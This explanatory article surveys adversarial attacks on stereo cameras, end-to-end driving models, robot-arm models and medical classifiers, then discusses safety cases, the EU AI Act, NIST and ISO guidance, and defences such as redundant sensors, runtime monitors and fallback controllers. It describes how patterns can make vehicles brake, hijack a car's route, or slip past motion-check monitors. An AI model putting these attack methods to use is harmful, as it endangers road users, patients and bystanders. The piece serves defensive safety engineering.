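A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from two lenses and measuring how far it shifts between them. The distance equals a constant of the camera divided by the shift. Suppose the constant is 84, with distance in metres and shift in pixels. A point 12 metres away then shifts by 7 pixels. If it lies on a striped surface whose pattern repeats every 3 pixels, shifts of 4 and 10 pixels match about equally well, so the camera could report 21 or 8.4 metres instead of 12.

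In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that attackers can use simple repeating patterns to control, quite finely, the distance a stereo camera estimates. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

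*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Sudden braking mainly endangers the traffic behind, but a car could brake too late if an obstacle seemed 20 metres farther away than it was.

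Systems other than large neural networks also have this weakness. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found it in two classical matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, which have no trained network, as well as in three deep-learning models and a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also reports that its printed patches fooled both deep models and traditional methods. Retraining the deep models on known patterns protected them well against those patterns, but a new search found others that still caused errors.

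Only some repeating patterns work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plainly repeated pattern gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The result depends on the pattern and on how the camera processes it, so a striped fence will not necessarily mislead a car. But Sara Rampazzi, who led the 2026 study, warns that ordinary repeating patterns can cause distance errors without an attacker. Her team found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that compares how well the competing matches fit, to detect and suppress ambiguous distances.

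A stereo camera needs both images to calculate distance, so the second lens is not an independent check on the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) showed this by placing a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and clean glass over the other. A solid-looking false surface appeared much closer to the camera than the real scene.

### End-to-end driving models

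Older driving software passes information from a detector to a tracker and then to a planner. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns camera images into driving decisions. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study attacks on these models and often assume unrealistic white-box access.

An error in one component does not always change what the vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could still fail to affect a complete driving system. It also cites a study in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could have reacted. Tests of an attack therefore have to include the vehicle's responses.

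In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the one with the highest score. With white-box access and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the front camera alone, they made the planners choose paths with collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7%. Computing each perturbation took one or two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Two of the planners include networks trained to predict collisions, but these use the same camera features as the rest of the planner, so an attack on the image can mislead them too. None of the four checks the final path with a separate geometric rule.

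These collision rates were calculated from planned paths on recorded scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark, so they don't account for a car's ability to replan after a mistake. The attacker would also need to intercept the camera feed, and someone with that access to a car's electronics might have simpler ways to cause a crash. Bouzidi and colleagues also designed patches for the backs of other vehicles, but they added these to the images digitally rather than printing them.

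An attack can also aim to change a car's destination without causing a crash. In Sun, Li and colleagues' *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim's and shows patterns on a rear screen. It tracks the victim's steering and changes the pattern to correct any deviation from the attacker's route. In a driving simulator, this led each of two end-to-end driving models to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack succeeded less often on routes with more intersections, working on 10 of 13 routes with three intersections for each model.

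To keep the patterns effective, Sun and colleagues optimised them against the most difficult backgrounds and sensor readings instead of an average over random ones. On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed twice in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and once at sunset, when a reflection changed the screen's colours. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful hijacks from 13 to 9 out of 14. But in four of the five failures, the victim had followed at least 98% of the attacker's route before drifting off it.

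The victim mostly obeyed traffic rules during these hijacks, so a monitor that checks only for dangerous driving could miss them. One that compares the car's position with its planned route should detect them quickly. The main results come from a simulator and require the attacker to have the victim's model or a similar one. Sun and colleagues also tried the attack on a small indoor model car, with a phone as the screen, but those conditions are very different from a full-size car on a public road.

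### Robot arms

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch against a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The patch was 18 centimetres square and stood in the workspace facing the overhead camera, without touching the robot. With the patch in place, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

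Any unfamiliar object in view might confuse a robot, so it helps to compare an optimised patch with a random one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, did this in simulation with a patch 25 centimetres square. They optimised it on one robot model, FastWAM, and then also used it against others, including LaWAM. The average success rates over four sets of tasks were:

| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
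|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |

The random patch alone accounts for more than half of FastWAM's performance loss, so the failure is one of ordinary reliability as much as security. The random patch barely affected LaWAM, but the optimised patch made it fail on most tasks, even though Liu and colleagues had not used LaWAM to design it. The attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles by placing the same patch beneath it.

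A failed task in these experiments usually means the robot did not pick up or place an object correctly. Such a failure is a nuisance in a warehouse but could be dangerous in an operating theatre or beside a person. The success rates do not separate harmless failures from movements that could injure someone.

### Medical images

Medical imaging is closer to the digital setting, because a scan normally reaches the network as a file. Someone who can edit the file can set individual pixels, and the perturbation doesn't have to survive printing, distance or changing light. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues attacked research classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. White-box PGD attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about zero.

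They also argued that fraud is a motive for such attacks. If an insurer used a network to decide whether a scan justified a payment, a dishonest clinic could perturb the scan before submitting it. The clinic would legitimately control the file, so it would not need to break into a hospital's computers. A doctor who looked at the perturbed scan would probably see nothing unusual and might overrule the network, but there would be no such protection if nobody checked the image.

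These results concern research classifiers and do not measure the risk in a working hospital. An outside attacker would need access to the files and some knowledge of the model. A diagnosis usually also depends on symptoms, earlier scans and other tests.

### The record of real incidents

There is no publicly documented case of a crash, injury or misdiagnosis caused by an adversarial perturbation. Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars, robots and medical classifiers described here, working in simulators, laboratories or places closed to the public.

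One likely reason is that criminals and vandals have easier options. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which works on people as well as cars and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Most cars also still have a driver who can ignore a false sign. Both reasons weaken as more vehicles operate without drivers, especially for attackers who want to affect machines without alerting people nearby.

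The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack might look like an ordinary malfunction. An attacker can remove a patch or switch off a projector within seconds, and an investigator may then find only that the car misjudged a distance. A striped surface could cause the same error by accident. Without the original camera images and a record of what the network computed from them, the investigator may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction.

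## Making the safety case: standards, law and system design

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts from a hazard, such as a car crossing a junction where it should have stopped, and explains why the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written such arguments for decades. Much of the evidence consists of failure rates. If a carmaker's network has a robust accuracy of 74%, close to the best result on CIFAR-10, that number is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under a specified attack, which is not comparable to the failure rates of the brakes and the wiring.

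### Why robust accuracy is not a failure rate

A failure rate counts failures per hour or per use, while robust accuracy assumes that somebody attacks every input. To get from robust accuracy to a risk, an engineer would need to estimate

risk of harm = P(attack) × P(network errs | attack) × P(harm | network errs under attack),

where the vertical bar means "given". Robust accuracy helps only with the probability that the network errs under attack. Raising it from 0% to 74% lowers that probability from 1 to 0.26, which divides the risk by about four. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has a target for the most critical functions of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Dividing a risk by four contributes very little towards a target like that.

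Even the factor of four assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the image. An attacker with a copy of the network can test attacks on different scenes before approaching the car, then use a scene where the attack works. If the network has a 74% chance of withstanding an attack on each of ten scenes, independently of the others, the chance that it withstands all ten is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

Nobody has a sound estimate of P(attack) either. No known crash has been caused by an adversarial perturbation, but an attack that nobody used last year may become common once someone publishes the code. Road testing cannot supply the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100 million hours, a carmaker needs about 300 million hours without a failure. That is 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for eight years, and if nobody attacked the cars in that time, the result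 would provide no evidence about attacks.

### Ten frames and one sticker

Suppose a car reads a sign in ten successive camera frames and accepts a reading that at least six frames share. If the network misreads each frame with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least six misreadings is

210 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁴ + (smaller terms for seven to ten) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 2 in 10 billion.

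Now suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the network misreads them in every frame, and it reads the rest correctly. The error rate per frame is still 1%, but the car now gets 1% of signs wrong, about 50 million times as many as before. Both cars would get the same score on a test that reports only accuracy per frame.

An attacker creates the second situation on purpose. If one perturbation fools the network in every frame, at least six misreadings of that sign are certain, and a vote over a hundred frames would also be wrong. The tests on commercial sign recognition showed that such a perturbation is hard to make for a real car, but the 2 in 10 billion figure does not measure that difficulty. The dependence also extends across vehicles, because a sticker that works on one car may work on every car with the same software, whereas a worn brake hose fails only in the car it is fitted to.

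### Survival time under attack

In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Umeå University), Meyers (2025) tries to measure robustness more the way engineers measure the reliability of other machines. Meyers surveyed attacks and defences for computer vision and concluded that common robustness metrics poorly indicate how a model performs against real attackers. In large-scale experiments, attackers could often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gave them a computational advantage over defenders.

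The thesis therefore uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or components last. A model's survival time is how long it works correctly before it fails. Developers can use Meyers's metric, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH), to predict failure under attack and reject vulnerable architectures early. For example, if training takes ten hours and an attack succeeds after two seconds on average, training takes the defender 18,000 times as long as the attack takes the attacker.

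This is a useful way to discard bad designs, but it doesn't yield the failure rate that a safety case needs. It measures how long an attacker must search, and a printed patch needs no further search once it exists. The measured time also depends on the attack, so a network that masks its gradients could appear to survive for a long time. Meyers also found that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. But lower precision means coarser rounding, which can itself mask gradients, so a safety case should rely on this result only alongside a test with an adaptive attack.

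### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The cybersecurity measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, termed adversarial examples in the Act.

Article 15 does not specify a numerical threshold, perturbation norm, perturbation budget or attack for testing robustness. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare robust accuracy. A provider could therefore report a clean accuracy of 95% without reporting how far it falls under attack.

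The EU AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in different paragraphs. One covers errors and faults that arise in the system or its surroundings, and allows backup or fail-safe plans as a remedy. Another covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities. A striped fence that confuses a stereo camera would come under the first, and a projector showing the same stripes would come under the second, although the camera makes the same mistake in both cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that machine-learning researchers draw a similar line between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. The paper also identifies shortcomings in the provisions and aims to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

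Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the products where an adversarial perturbation could injure someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Product or use | How the requirement reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometric identification | Article 15 applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
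| Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Article 15 applies directly, unless the Commission limits it because device law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aircraft | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules | No fixed date |
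| Cars | Vehicle law is to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course" | No fixed date |

A further exemption lets a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading network in 2030 that never had to satisfy Article 15. The exemption might even discourage repairs such as retraining a network against a new attack, because regulators could treat retraining as a significant change, which would bring the whole system under the Act.

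Technical standards could supply the missing numbers. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one such standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

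### NIST, ISO and aviation guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning as non-binding guidance. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). Adversarial perturbations fall under evasion, which compromises the integrity of a system's output. The taxonomy also includes attacks on availability. Some of these make a network use more energy or take longer to answer, and in a vehicle, braking half a second late may be as dangerous as misreading the scene.

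NIST recommends testing defences with strong adaptive attacks. It considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification promising, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also warns that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that most defences have been adopted because they seem to work. A certificate for one image at one perturbation budget doesn't prove that the whole system is secure.

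The real attacks NIST describes are mostly crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. A safety case that covers only PGD would omit methods that criminals are known to use.

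For road vehicles, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Failures caused by adversarial perturbations fit ISO 21448 better, because the system produces a wrong output even though every component works as designed.

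ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument. The document covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and ISO expects manufacturers to re-evaluate the argument periodically once vehicles are on the road. Re-evaluation matters for robustness because a new attack can suddenly invalidate a robustness figure without any change to the car. The document has no separate clause on deliberate attacks, which carmakers usually handle under a cybersecurity standard. The safety and security teams therefore have to agree on who covers attacks that don't require breaking into the car's systems, such as adversarial stickers. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026.

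The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with AI that assists people, issuing guidance for applications that enhance human capabilities (Level 1) and for teams of humans and AI (Level 2). The guidance introduces "learning assurance", which sets objectives for how developers train and check a model. *MLEAP Project* (2023), an EASA presentation on research into approving machine learning, lists evidence of generalisation and robustness among the agency's top three challenges. EASA issued the objectives before there was a settled way to show that a model met them.

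Work on aviation standards was late to consider deliberate attacks. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) warned that the standards being drafted covered only unintentional errors, and called it imperative to include security in the first edition. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this general framework as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

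### Independent sensors

Without an official threshold for the network, a manufacturer can assume that an attacker will sometimes fool it, and can try to show that no one will get hurt as a result. The most familiar way to do this is to add sensors.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle on one approach in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it on one approach in a million. But if heavy rain blinds both on one approach in 10,000, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, and improving either sensor in dry weather barely changes it. An attacker who can affect both sensors can cause the same joint failure at a time and place of their choosing.

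The rule for combining sensors affects which attacks are easier. If the car brakes when either of two sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to fake an obstacle. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the reverse is true. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must fool two sensors to do either. A third sensor adds cost, and some tasks do not have three suitable sensors. For instance, radar cannot read a speed limit sign, and a stored map can confirm a permanent sign but not one that a road crew has just put up.

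Two networks that share a camera provide much weaker redundancy than independent sensors, because perturbations transfer between separately trained networks. Sensors can also lose their independence when one trained network merges camera and radar data, because an attacker with white-box access can then compute gradients for both inputs at once. NIST notes that multimodal models were more resilient in some studies but failed in others when every modality was attacked simultaneously. Processing each sensor's data separately and comparing the results with a simple fixed rule at least forces the attacker to solve several problems.

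### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors are designed to detect adversarial inputs, but NIST cites work showing that this is as difficult as building a defence. A monitor that shares internal features with the network it monitors is no better protected than the driving planners' collision predictors.

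Monitors that check the output against physical facts are more promising. A car cannot jump three metres sideways between frames, and an obstacle that the camera places at 50 metres should not return a radar echo from 30. These checks catch an attack only if it produces an inconsistency, so a patch that makes an obstacle seem to approach smoothly passes the motion check.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one frame in 1,000 raises 108 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row reduces the number but delays the response. An attacker may also trigger the alarm deliberately, for example to force emergency braking in heavy traffic, so the safety case has to treat the response as a possible hazard too.

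### A simpler fallback controller

Engineers can let a complex controller drive and add a simple one that can take over and whose behaviour they can prove. The simple controller might brake whenever the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance. The proof assumes that the measurements are correct and that the vehicle can reach a safe state.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking starts and 40 while braking, so the fallback must act at 50 metres. Suppose a pattern makes an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away than it is, an error that researchers have produced on a commercial stereo camera. The fallback acts when the true distance is 30 metres. The car then has 20 metres in which to brake and hits the obstacle at

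√(20² − 2 × 5 × 20) ≈ 14 metres per second,

or about 51 km/h. The controller did exactly what its designers proved it would do. A fallback that takes its distance from radar would have stopped in time, provided the attacker had not deceived the radar as well.

A safe state is not always available. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway replaces one danger with another.

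### Limits on operating conditions

A manufacturer can restrict a system to conditions where safety is easier to show, such as a mapped route, daylight or low speed. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The restriction relies on the system detecting when it leaves the domain. It protects well against hazards that arise by chance, because a shuttle that never drives in fog never has to recognise a stop sign in fog, but an attacker can act inside the domain.

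Some operating limits still help against attackers. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the same 20-metre error would make the car hit the obstacle before the fallback reacted, but with about an eighth of the energy. Restricting access to a system can help more than restricting the weather it operates in. A fence keeps strangers from bringing adversarial stickers near a factory robot, and a scanner that digitally signs each image lets an insurer detect later editing. But the signature is useless if the dishonest clinic controls the signing key or can alter what the scanner records.

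### A small verifiable model or a large accurate one

A manufacturer could also choose a network small enough to verify, but for image recognition this currently sacrifices too much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified CNN-7 has 57.19% clean and 35.49% certified accuracy, while the best large vision transformer has 95.76% clean accuracy.

Suppose, to be as unfair as possible to the large network, that a future attack defeats it every time. If attackers perturb a share a of all inputs, the error rates are

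- large network: 4.24% × (1 − a) + 100% × a
- small network: at most 42.81% × (1 − a) + 64.51% × a

The small network is certain to make fewer errors only when a, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds about 52%. At a budget of 2/255, where the best comparable network has 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy, the break-even share falls to about 16%. Few cameras or scanners are likely to be attacked that often. A single catastrophic error could still outweigh many small ones, but a proof that covers only a third of images would not reliably prevent it.

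When the input is only a handful of measurements, as it is for the ACAS Xu networks, a larger network would have to be much more accurate to make up for losing the proofs that verifiers can give for small ones. Many systems can use both kinds of model, with a large network to interpret the scene and a small verified component that can veto dangerous actions. The small component needs measurements that do not come from the large network, because if the large network places an obstacle at 50 metres when it is at 30, an action proved safe for 50 metres may not be safe.
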